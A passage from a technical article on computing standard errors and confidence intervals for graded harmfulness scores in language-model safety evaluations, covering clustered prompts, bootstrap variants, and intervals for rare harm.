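where $s_i$ is the score on question *i*, $\bar s$ is the average, and C.L.T. stands for the central limit theorem. This is the sample-variance formula. For scores that are all 0 or 1 he gives the proportion formula as a special case. He suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under the score and listing the number of questions, so the running example would read 0.275 (0.026) with *n* = 200. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) presents the same advice to a wider audience.

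Miller also notes that Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models made this mistake. It used the proportion formula for all its standard errors, including those for fractional scores such as F1, which can give partial credit for an answer. He writes that the resulting intervals "will tend to be conservative (too wide)." The same problem applies to a three-label harmfulness score. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators.

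The "special case" isn't quite exact, because one formula divides by *n* − 1 and the other by *n*, giving standard errors of 0.0253 and 0.0252 for the harmful rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) deliberately divides by *n*, for fractional scores as well as for 0/1 ones. Software defaults differ too. According to the documentation for SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, its function for the standard error of the mean divides by *n* − 1 by default, while NumPy's standard deviation divides by *n*. With 200 responses the choice changes the standard error by 0.25%, so a much larger difference between a team's figures comes from some other mistake.

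The main tools now apply the sample-variance formula by default. The widely used open-source test suite lm-evaluation-harness, as documented in its *Metrics*, computes the standard error of any mean as the sample standard deviation divided by √*n* and bootstraps every other summary statistic. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, cites Miller for the standard error of its overall score, which is an average over 1,000 tasks, each combining several pass/fail verdicts.

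Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats the two cases separately. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, its `stderr()` and `ci()` functions work from the mean and spread of the scores, and `ci_wilson()` is for 0/1 scores only. The `ci()` multiplier comes from Student's *t* distribution and is slightly larger than 1.96 because the spread is estimated. For 200 responses the multiplier is 1.972 and the interval becomes 0.223 to 0.327. Chandrahas makes the same distinction, with binomial intervals for 0/1 scores and the bootstrap for continuous ones.

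Two details in Inspect can mislead a team using three labels. Its documentation recommends `ci_wilson()` for "binary scores such as accuracy", but its `accuracy()` function can count a partly correct answer as 0.5, so the scores it averages aren't always binary. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* lists the default conversion for text labels: correct becomes 1, partial 0.5, and incorrect or no answer 0. Any word the default converter doesn't recognize also becomes 0 unless the user supplies another converter, so a grader that returned the words "harmful", "neutral" and "benign" would produce a harmfulness score of 0 with a standard error of 0, making the model look perfectly safe. It is safer to have the scorer return the numbers 1, *w* and 0 directly.

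### When a wide interval does damage

Some teams may prefer the wider interval as a precaution, but whether it is cautious depends on the decision. Suppose a developer will release the model only if the upper end of the interval is below 0.40. The upper end is 0.326 with the correct formula and 0.337 with the proportion formula, so the model passes either way. With a limit of 0.33, the model would pass with the correct formula and fail with the proportion formula. Using the wrong formula would then delay a release, which is better than letting a harmful model through.

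When the question is whether harm has increased, the wider interval from the proportion formula is the less cautious choice, because it can lead the team to dismiss a more harmful update as noise. Suppose the team updates the model, tests it on 200 fresh prompts and gets 46 harmful, 50 neutral and 104 benign responses. The score rises from 0.275 to 0.355. Because the two sets of prompts are independent, the variances of the two scores add, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.0262² + 0.0289²) = 0.039. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.004 to 0.156 and excludes zero. With the proportion formula, the standard error is 0.046 and the interval runs from −0.011 to 0.171, so the team would report no significant change.

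The proportion formula also wastes data, because the team would need about 291 responses to bring the formula's standard error down to 0.0262, although 200 already give that precision.

The extra width is also not a sensible margin for other problems, such as grader mistakes or several responses to the same prompt, because its size depends on the weight and the mix of labels, not on how large those problems are. In the running dataset, the nominal 95% interval has about 98% coverage. A model with no neutral responses gets no extra width, so two error bars in one table can have different coverage under the same "95%" heading. A team that wants a more cautious interval can multiply the correct standard error by 2.58 instead of 1.96 and label the result 99%.

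## Resampling, and prompts answered more than once

The sample-variance formula works for a plain average of independent responses. A team may instead report a ratio or a ranking, or collect several responses to each prompt, which are then not independent. The bootstrap handles both cases if it resamples prompts, keeping each prompt's responses together. If the 200 responses in the running dataset came from 40 prompts answered five times each, resampling single responses could make the interval little more than half as wide as it should be.

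### The percentile bootstrap

For *n* independent responses, the percentile bootstrap turns the resampling described earlier into an interval:

1. Draw *n* responses from the data with replacement.
2. Compute the score of this resample exactly as for the original data.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

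Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use and 15,000 or more when accuracy matters. Extra resamples reduce the variation caused by random sampling on the computer, so two people analysing the same data get nearly the same interval, but they add no information about the model under test.

For a plain average, we can calculate the bootstrap standard error by hand. With neutral counted as half, one draw from the running dataset has the variance found earlier, 0.1369, so the average of 200 draws has a standard error of √(0.1369/200) = 0.0262. The sample-variance formula gives the same number to four decimal places. Hesterberg shows that the bootstrap standard error of a mean is √((*n* − 1)/*n*) times *s*/√*n*, which makes it slightly too small, by 0.25% for 200 responses and 5% for 10.

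The percentile interval for the running dataset is about 0.225 to 0.328, compared with 0.224 to 0.326 from the formula. The last digit means little, because a resampled score can only change in steps of 0.0025.

Switching to the bootstrap would thus give a better interval to a team that uses the proportion formula, with its standard error of 0.0316, but not to a team that already uses the sample-variance formula. The bootstrap also can't draw a label that the data don't contain, so it fails when no response is harmful.

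### Scores without a simple formula

Resampling is more useful when the score isn't a plain average, such as the harmful share of the responses left after neutral ones are dropped. The denominator of that share is random, and the bootstrap accounts for this by dropping the neutral responses again in each resample.

In a small dataset, a resample may contain no clear labels, which makes the ratio undefined. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of models that defend against AI-generated social engineering, excludes such resamples when calculating the interval. If the ratio's denominator is zero in the original data, it reports the result as undefined rather than zero.

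For a ratio of two rates ("twice as harmful"), a symmetric interval can lead to different conclusions depending on whether it is computed on the ratio or on its logarithm. Hesterberg illustrates this with medical data. Of 3,338 people with high blood pressure, 55 developed cardiovascular disease, against 21 of 2,676 with low blood pressure, so the risk was about 2.1 times as high. The resampled ratios have a long right tail, and their percentile interval is 1.31 to 3.70. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The same method applied to the logarithm excludes no difference, so an analyst could choose the scale that gives the preferred answer. The percentile interval gives the same answer on both scales.

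The bootstrap works less well for medians. The median of the running dataset is 0, because 120 of the 200 responses are benign, and almost every resample also has a median of 0. The resulting interval has no width and isn't useful for measuring harm. A median makes more sense with finer ratings, say from 0 to 100. Even then, the bootstrap standard error is unreliable in small samples because it depends on the gaps between a few middle values, although Hesterberg considers the percentile interval acceptable. He warns that the bootstrap fails altogether for a maximum, so it can't put an interval on the score of "the most harmful response" in a sample.

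Resampling suits rankings well because no simple formula shows how often the same order would recur. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, ranks four models with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts wins and losses in pairwise comparisons into a strength for each competitor. It refits Bradley–Terry on 10,000 resamples and gets the same order every time.

The bootstrap can also give an interval for a composite score, such as the highest harmful rate among ten categories of prompt. Each resample requires repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the worst category. The highest of ten noisy rates tends to overestimate the true highest rate, and a percentile interval doesn't correct for that.

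### Five responses to each of 40 prompts

Now suppose the 200 responses came from 40 prompts answered five times each, with the same 30 harmful, 50 neutral and 120 benign labels. The methods so far would still give a standard error of 0.0262. But some prompts draw harmful answers more often than others, so five responses to one prompt tend to be alike and provide less information than responses to five different prompts. Statisticians call such a group a **cluster**.

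The **intraclass correlation**, *r*, is the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters. If a score has variance σ², differences between prompts contribute *r*σ², and chance in the model's answers and in the grading contributes the remaining (1 − *r*)σ². In Miller's evenly spread case, where the two parts were 1/12 and 1/6, *r* is 1/3.

Two responses to the same prompt share the part that comes from the prompt, so their covariance is *r*σ². The sum of *k* responses to one prompt contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances:

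$$\text{Var}(\text{sum}) = k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2 = k\sigma^2\,[1 + (k-1)r].$$

With *N* independent prompts, the variance of the total is *N* times as large. Dividing the total by *Nk* to get the average divides the variance by (*Nk*)²:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{Nk}\,[1 + (k-1)r].$$

The fraction is the variance for *Nk* independent responses. The bracketed term is the variance inflation, which survey statisticians call the design effect. At *k* = 5 and *r* = 0.5 it equals 3, so the standard error is 0.0262 × √3 = 0.045 and the interval runs from 0.186 to 0.364. The 200 responses give about the same precision as 67 independent ones.

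| Intraclass correlation | Correct standard error | Proportion formula (0.0316) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0262 | 21% too wide |
| 0.11 | 0.0314 | about right |
| 0.5 | 0.0453 | 30% too narrow |
| 1 | 0.0585 | 46% too narrow |

The proportion formula overstates the spread of half-scores here and ignores the similarity of repeated responses. These two errors cancel when 1 + 4*r* = 0.1994/0.1369, which gives *r* = 0.114. A team could therefore get the right interval by accident, but the value of *r* at which they cancel changes with the mix of labels and the number of repeats, so it can't serve as a general rule.

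These figures apply to claims about prompts in general. If the team cares only about these 40 prompts, the variation between them doesn't add to the error, and the variance is (1 − *r*)σ²/(*Nk*). At *r* = 0.5 the standard error is 0.0185, smaller than the routine 0.0262.

To bootstrap this narrower interval, we keep all 40 prompts and resample the five responses within each. The resulting standard error is 11% too small, because the factor √((*n* − 1)/*n*) now applies with *n* = 5. Multiplying it by √(*k*/(*k* − 1)), where *k* is the number of responses per prompt, corrects this. Hesterberg encountered a more extreme case in a British government survey of welfare fraud, which had sampled two people from each subgroup. The bootstrap would have made its standard errors 29% too small.

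### The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap

The team doesn't have to know *r* to get the right interval. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which we can write as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score of response *i* to prompt *c* and $\bar s$ is the overall average. The formula adds up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them. If all five responses to a prompt are more harmful than average, their deviations reinforce each other, and if they vary independently, the deviations partly cancel.

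*Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), describes the most widely used version of the cluster-robust variance estimate. For a plain average, this version multiplies the basic estimate by *G*/(*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of clusters. With 40 prompts as the clusters, this raises the standard error by 1.3%.

When every prompt has the same number of responses, you can get the same result more simply by averaging the scores for each prompt and applying the sample-variance formula to the averages. At *r* = 0.5 the 40 averages have a standard deviation of about 0.287, so the standard error is 0.287/√40 ≈ 0.045.

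The correction can be large. Miller computed clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the unclustered one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates each maths question into many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

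The **cluster bootstrap** does the same by changing the first step of the algorithm. It draws 40 prompts with replacement and keeps all five responses to each prompt drawn. If the grader labeled each response three times, all 15 labels stay with their prompt.

In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) used this method to test how often AI agents take harmful actions in simulated email, calendar and document services. They ran each task five times, which inflates the variance by a factor of 2.9 at the intraclass correlation of 0.48 found in a pilot study. For the unsafe action rate, they marked a run as 1 if its score was negative and 0 otherwise, averaged the marks for each of the 24 safety tasks, and resampled the tasks 10,000 times. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories, also resamples whole prompts with all their responses.

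When a statistical model is refitted to each resample, the software may wrongly merge two copies of a prompt into one large cluster if they share an identifier. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) avoids this by giving every drawn copy a new identifier.

### A simulation of five bootstrap methods

With repeated responses, there are several plausible ways to resample, and most of them are wrong. In July 2026 the job-search company Indeed compared five of them in a post on its engineering blog. Its simulated model assigned one of four labels to each input and was right 70% of the time. For each setting, the company generated 2,000 datasets, drew 5,000 resamples from each, and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true accuracy of 0.70. With 200 inputs it found:

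| Method | Runs per input | What it resamples | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | Inputs | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Cluster | 5 | Inputs, with all their runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Hierarchical | 5 | Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Single-draw | 5 | Inputs, then one run from each | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Majority label | 5 | Inputs, each reduced to its most common label | 0.0% | 0.089 |

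Differences of less than about one percentage point could be chance, so the ordinary and cluster methods both have the right coverage. The averages for each input vary partly because the inputs differ and partly because an average of five runs is still a little noisy. The cluster bootstrap works because resampling whole inputs reproduces both kinds of variation in the right proportions.

The hierarchical version counts the noise within inputs twice, because the averages already contain it and drawing runs again within each input adds more. The added variance, before dividing by the number of inputs, is (1 − *r*)σ²(*k* − 1)/*k*². In this simulation, that should make the interval 1.31 times as wide as the cluster bootstrap's, which matches the observed widths. The excess width depends heavily on *r*. At *r* = 0.5 with five runs it is only 6%, so published intervals of this kind aren't necessarily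 much too wide. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses the two-stage method, drawing from 53 top-level units and then from the cases within each.

The single-draw version averages all five runs per input to get its estimate, but uses only one run per input in each resample. Its interval is therefore as wide as that of a less accurate estimate based on one run per input.

The majority-label interval never contains the true value because it estimates a different quantity. If each run is right 70% of the time and there are only two possible labels, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. The interval is then centred near 0.78 instead of 0.70, and more data only narrows it around the wrong value.

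In a safety evaluation, a majority vote over several responses to each prompt can miss most of the harmful responses. If every prompt elicits a harmful response 15% of the time, at least three of five responses are harmful for only 2.7% of prompts, so the vote would understate the harmful rate by a factor of more than five. The vote gives the correct rate only if the deployed system also generates several responses and takes a vote.

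Indeed's simulation has a very low intraclass correlation, about 0.025, as Indeed acknowledges. Each repeat was therefore almost as informative as a new input, and five runs cut the width of the interval to 47% of its single-run value. At a correlation of 0.5, they would cut it only to 77%. The simulation also had at least 100 inputs in every setting and an accuracy far from 0 or 1, so it doesn't show how the cluster bootstrap performs with 20 prompts or a harmful rate of 1%.

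The company also tested the clustered formula, which had a coverage of 94.7% and a width of 0.0594, practically the same as the cluster bootstrap. Because the same code works for other metrics, Indeed still prefers the bootstrap as a default. For a plain harmfulness score, the formula is just as good and needs no simulation.

### More prompts or more repeats

The variance formula also helps a team decide how to spend its budget. In terms of the number of prompts *N* and the number of responses per prompt *k*, the standard error is

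$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}}.$$

Adding prompts can make the standard error as small as we like. Adding repeats can't reduce it below √*r* times its value for one response per prompt. For 200 prompts with the same mix of labels as the running dataset, the standard errors are:

| Responses per prompt | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0262 |
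| 3 | 0.0165 | 0.0214 |
| 5 | 0.0138 | 0.0203 |
| No limit | 0.0083 | 0.0185 |

Indeed recommends starting with three or five repeats if the budget allows, using them to estimate *r*, and then deciding whether more would help. The estimate comes from two quantities. *B* is *k* times the variance of the prompt averages, and *W* is the average variance within prompts:

$$\hat r = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)W}.$$

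When the true value is near zero, the estimate can come out slightly negative, and the usual practice is to set it to 0.

*r* varies too much for a rule of thumb to replace this estimate. Indeed ran five small models on maths and biology exam questions and compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers. For the difference between the two, *r* ranged from about 0 to 0.89. Five runs roughly halved the width of the interval at the low end of that range and barely changed it at the high end.

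If the total number of responses is fixed, new prompts are always at least as good as repeats. At *r* = 0.5, 200 responses give a standard error of 0.0262 with 200 prompts, 0.0320 with 100 prompts answered twice each, and 0.0453 with 40 prompts answered five times each. Repeats make sense when new prompts are expensive, for instance because experts have to write them.

Suppose writing a prompt costs *C*, and generating and grading one response costs *c*. Minimising the variance for a given budget gives

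$$k = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}.$$

If a prompt costs as much as 20 responses, the best number of responses per prompt is four or five at *r* = 0.5 and about 13 at *r* = 0.1. A team that already has more prompts than it can afford to run should collect one response for each prompt it uses.

### Prompts from one template or source

Different prompts can also form a cluster. For example, a model that refuses one version of a rewritten prompt in AIR-Bench will probably refuse the others. The same inflation formula applies, with the number of prompts per source in place of *k*.

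In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the routine interval on real results. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, creates many versions of each grade-school maths problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when they came from only 10 templates. The routine interval had about the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell to 51% with 10 templates.

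The intraclass correlation for templates was 0.74 in a separate pilot sample, so the standard deviation was expected to grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. The measured factor was 3.52. Qiu attributes the gap to the comparison sample, which was unusually precise because its 100 different templates were a large share of those available. Correcting for this raised the predicted factor to 3.49.

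Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.04 in SWE-bench Verified. Small correlations still matter in large clusters, as MacKinnon and colleagues emphasise. With 500 responses per cluster, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by six.

When clusters are nested, the team should resample the largest group that can vary by chance. If it takes five responses to each of four rewrites of a base prompt, all 20 responses belong to one cluster. *Beyond Detection* resamples 20 families of scenarios, keeping every variant of a family together. In *What Proves You Wrong*, each set of papers produced six comparisons, and resampling whole sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons.

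Groups of responses count as clusters if a repeat of the test would draw different groups. Topic categories usually don't count, even when responses within a category are alike. For instance, a new edition of AIR-Bench built from the same documents would cover the same categories.

Qiu shows the difference by dividing MATH-500, a set of maths problems, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each sample took its problems from only 12 groups, the scores varied far more, and the inflation formula predicted the increase fairly well. When every sample had the same mix of groups, the extra variation disappeared and the routine interval had 99% coverage. A high intraclass correlation for topics therefore doesn't justify widening the interval if the mix of topics is fixed.

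Published practice is less consistent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro as clusters and resamples them. This is right if the subjects represent a larger population of subjects. Otherwise, it probably makes the intervals too wide. Indeed avoided the question by analysing maths and biology separately.

### Too few clusters

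Clustered methods learn how much prompts or sources differ from the clusters in the data, so they need a reasonable number of them. Qiu measured the coverage of the cluster bootstrap as the same number of problems came from fewer and fewer sources:

| Test | Sources × problems per source | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 × 2 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 × 5 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 × 10 | 85% |
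| SWE-bench Verified | 8 × 5 | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 × 10 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 × 20 | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 × 40 | 0% |

With a single source, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. With two, the factor √((*n* − 1)/*n*) makes the standard error 29% too small on average, and it is smaller still if the two sources happen to be alike.

More responses per cluster don't solve this. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* had 20 items with 84 responses each, but harmful compliance was so rare that its statistical model couldn't be fitted to 26 of 1,000 resamples. It used an ordinary formula-based test for harm instead. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of models under misleading context, requires at least 20 distinct source clusters to draw any inference about a model. That minimum is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee reliable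 intervals, given the 93% coverage with 20 templates.

Some of the shortfall is easy to correct. The factor *G*/(*G* − 1) removes the average bias. The multiplier should come from Student's *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom, which makes it 2.02 for 40 clusters and 2.26 for 10.

MacKinnon and colleagues also favour a jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with one cluster left out at a time. For a plain average over clusters of equal size, it gives the same standard error as the corrected formula, so it helps only when cluster sizes differ. For regression models, they recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in the sample and randomly flips the signs of its residuals.

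None of these can reveal differences between sources that the data don't contain. Qiu therefore estimates *r* from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the routine standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of problems per source. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated samples, including those with one or two repositories. He recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. But *r* is specific to a model and benchmark, and it varied considerably among the 129 systems in the SWE-bench data, so a team testing a much safer model than before can't assume the old value still applies.

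The method also worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Safety teams use the same kind of score when they report the share of prompts that elicit at least one harmful response in several attempts, so the correction needs a separate check before they use it for these scores.

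## Intervals when responses are few or harm is rare

Suppose the team tests a safer model on 50 prompts and gets 0 harmful, 4 neutral and 46 benign labels. The harmful rate is 0/50, so the proportion formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/50) = 0 and an interval from 0 to 0, even though 50 responses can't prove that the model never gives a harmful one. The sample-variance formula also gives a standard error of 0, because all 50 scores are identical.

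The bootstrap fails in the same way. It draws every resample from the 50 observed labels, none of which is harmful, so all 10,000 resamples have a harmful rate of 0. If the true harmful rate were 2%, 36% of samples of 50 would contain no harmful responses (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364), and for each of those samples both methods would produce intervals that exclude the true rate.

With only one harmful label, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. It runs from 0 to 6%, because about 36% of resamples omit that label and fewer than 2% contain it more than three times. The intervals described next have upper limits of about 10.5%.

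### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The proportion formula computes its standard error from the observed rate, which is why it breaks down at zero. The Wilson interval instead tests every possible true rate *p*. It keeps *p* if the observed rate p̂ lies within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of it, where the standard error is the one that would apply if *p* were true, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the limits

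$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With no harmful responses, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 50 responses, the upper limit is 3.84/53.84 = 7.1%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. If *X* is the number of harmful responses in a new sample and *x* is the number observed, the limits solve

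$$P(X \ge x \mid p_{\text{lower}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_{\text{upper}}) = 0.025.$$

When *x* = 0, the lower limit is 0 and the second equation becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.025^(1/50), which is also 7.1%.

| Method | 0 harmful in 50 | 1 harmful in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion formula | 0 to 0 | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 6% |
| Wilson | 0 to 7.1% | 0.35% to 10.5% |
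| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 7.1% | 0.05% to 10.6% |

A team that needs only an upper limit on the harmful rate can put the whole 5% error on the upper side. With zero harmful responses out of 50, the Clopper–Pearson limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, approximates this limit as 3/*n*, or 6% here. The one-sided limit of 5.8% and the two-sided limit of 7.1% are both correct at 95% confidence, so a report should state which kind it uses.

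The choice of interval matters less for the running dataset, which has 30 harmful responses in 200. The Wilson interval is 10.7% to 20.6%, and the proportion formula gives 10.1% to 19.9%.

### Why a larger sample may not help

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the proportion formula for many rates and sample sizes. For any fixed sample size, coverage falls to 0 as the true rate approaches 0. Coverage also doesn't rise steadily with sample size. At a true rate of 0.5%, it is 94.5% with 591 observations but 79.2% with 592.

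This happens because the count of harmful responses is a whole number. One harmful response in 591 gives an upper limit just above 0.5%, and one in 592 gives a limit just below it. About 15% of samples contain exactly one harmful response, and their intervals all miss the true rate once the sample size reaches 592.

Some textbooks allow the proportion formula if the expected numbers of harmful and non-harmful responses are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that the formula's coverage can still fall to about 87% in large samples that satisfy this rule, compared with 93.6% for the Wilson interval. The team also can't check the rule, because the expected numbers depend on the unknown true rate.

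The Wilson interval's coverage can be too low when the true rate is very close to zero. For one harmful response in 50, its lower limit is 0.35%. If the true rate is slightly below that, the interval lies entirely above it whenever the sample contains a harmful response, and coverage is only about 84%. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower limit for a single harmful response with 0.051/*n*, which is 0.1% here. Without this correction, the interval errs by overstating harm, which is at least cautious for a safety claim.

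### Simulations with small evaluations

Another option is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a **prior**, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. Updating the prior with the data gives the **posterior**, and the middle 95% of the posterior is called a credible interval. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, *x* harmful responses in *n* give the posterior Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1). For 0 in 50, the interval is 0.05% to 7.0%.

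Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets of pass/fail results at each of four sizes, *N* = 3, 10, 30 and 100. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, using 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

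At *N* = 100, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than intended, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage even in small samples. The normal and bootstrap intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, most of which are far from zero, so it understates the shortfall when harm is rare. For 100 responses and a true harmful rate of 2%, we calculate that the proportion formula has a coverage of about 87%. At a true rate of 1%, coverage falls to about 63%, because 37% of samples contain no harmful response.

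Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested lower rates directly. The simulations used twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98% and samples of up to 100, with 2,000 datasets for each combination:

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion formula | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.183 |
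| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and adds 0.5 instead of 1 to each count. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100 and recommends Wilson over Jeffreys, mainly to keep the methods in one software package frequentist. On small samples drawn from real benchmark results, the gap in coverage was narrower, with 91.0% for the bootstrap and 95.8% for Wilson.

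The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a harmful rate. Clopper–Pearson is the only method in the table with guaranteed coverage of at least 95%, though Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". In Arawjo's simulations, its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's, which seems acceptable when a release decision depends on the upper limit.

### Few harmful responses from repeated prompts

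All these intervals assume independent responses. Bowyer and colleagues also tested clustered data. They gave the model an overall success rate θ and drew each cluster's own rate from Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ)). The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + *d*), so a small *d* makes the clusters differ widely.

Their Bayesian method estimates θ and *d* together. It draws 10,000 pairs of values from the prior, weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts given that pair, resamples the pairs according to those weights, and takes percentiles of θ. This was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. In small samples, coverage was too low for intervals based on either the ordinary or the clustered standard error, and also for Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore clusters.

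With no harmful labels, the clustered formula also gives a standard error of 0. Suppose the 50 responses came from 10 prompts answered five times each. If *d* = 1, so that the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the probability that one prompt gives no harmful response in five is

$$(1-\theta)\left(1-\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{\theta}{3}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{\theta}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{\theta}{5}\right).$$

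The probability that none of the 10 prompts produces a harmful response is the probability for one prompt raised to the tenth power. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives an upper limit of about 15% on the rate of harmful responses. The limit is 7.1% if responses to the same prompt are independent and 31% if they are always identical, because the 10 prompts then provide only 10 observations.

Fifty identical scores contain no information about how alike the responses to one prompt are, so they can't be used to determine which of these limits is right. The team has to take the correlation from other data, as Qiu does. The Bayesian method does this through its prior on *d*. Even when Bowyer and colleagues fixed θ at particular values, they drew *d* from the distribution that the method assumes, so their results don't show how well it works when responses within a cluster are much more alike than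 the prior suggests.

### Three labels and the Dirichlet posterior

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals apply to a single share, such as the harmful rate or the combined rate of harmful and neutral responses. They don't apply to the harmfulness score when neutral counts as a half, because they would treat the four neutral responses as two harmful ones, as the proportion formula does.

For a sample of 50 responses with four neutral labels and no harmful ones, the sample-variance formula gives an interval from 0.002 to 0.078. All of the interval's width comes from the neutral labels, so it doesn't account for harmful responses that the sample missed. If 4% of a model's responses are harmful and 8% are neutral, its true score is 0.08, just above this interval, but 13% of samples of 50 from that model contain no harmful responses.

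The **Dirichlet distribution** extends the beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1. We give each label a prior count and add the observed count. If the sums are *a* for harmful, *b* for neutral and *c* for benign, with total *A* = *a* + *b* + *c*, the posterior mean and variance of the score are

$$m = \frac{a + wb}{A}, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{1}{A+1}\left(\frac{a + w^2 b}{A} - m^2\right).$$

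With a prior count of 1 for each label, counts of 0 harmful, 4 neutral and 46 benign become 1, 5 and 47. The posterior mean at *w* = 0.5 is (1 + 2.5)/53 = 0.066, with a standard deviation of 0.027. To find the 95% interval, a computer draws many sets of the three label shares from the posterior, calculates the score for each set, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores. This works better than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations because the posterior has a longer tail on the right.

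| Method | Centre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-variance formula | 0.040 | 0.002 to 0.078 |
| Dirichlet, prior counts of 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.018 to 0.108 |
| Dirichlet, prior counts of 1 | 0.066 | 0.025 to 0.127 |

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of posterior for graded answers, with any set of weights. But it gives every question its own prior, which suits running a fixed set of questions many times. With one response per prompt, this prior would outweigh the data, because each of our 50 prompts would contribute three imaginary responses and one real one. The estimated score would be 0.385 instead of 0.066. As Hariri and colleagues prove, a uniform prior leaves the ranking of models unchanged, but the score itself would be useless as a measure of harm. A team with one response per prompt should therefore pool the counts first, as in the calculation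 above.

### How much the prior matters

Prior counts of 1 act like three extra responses, one with each label, whose average score is 0.5. The posterior mean is the average over all 53 responses, (50 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.5)/53 = 0.066. In the running dataset of 200 responses, the same prior moves the score only from 0.275 to 0.278. With prior counts of 10, the estimate for the 50 responses would rise to 0.21, and most of that value would come from the prior.

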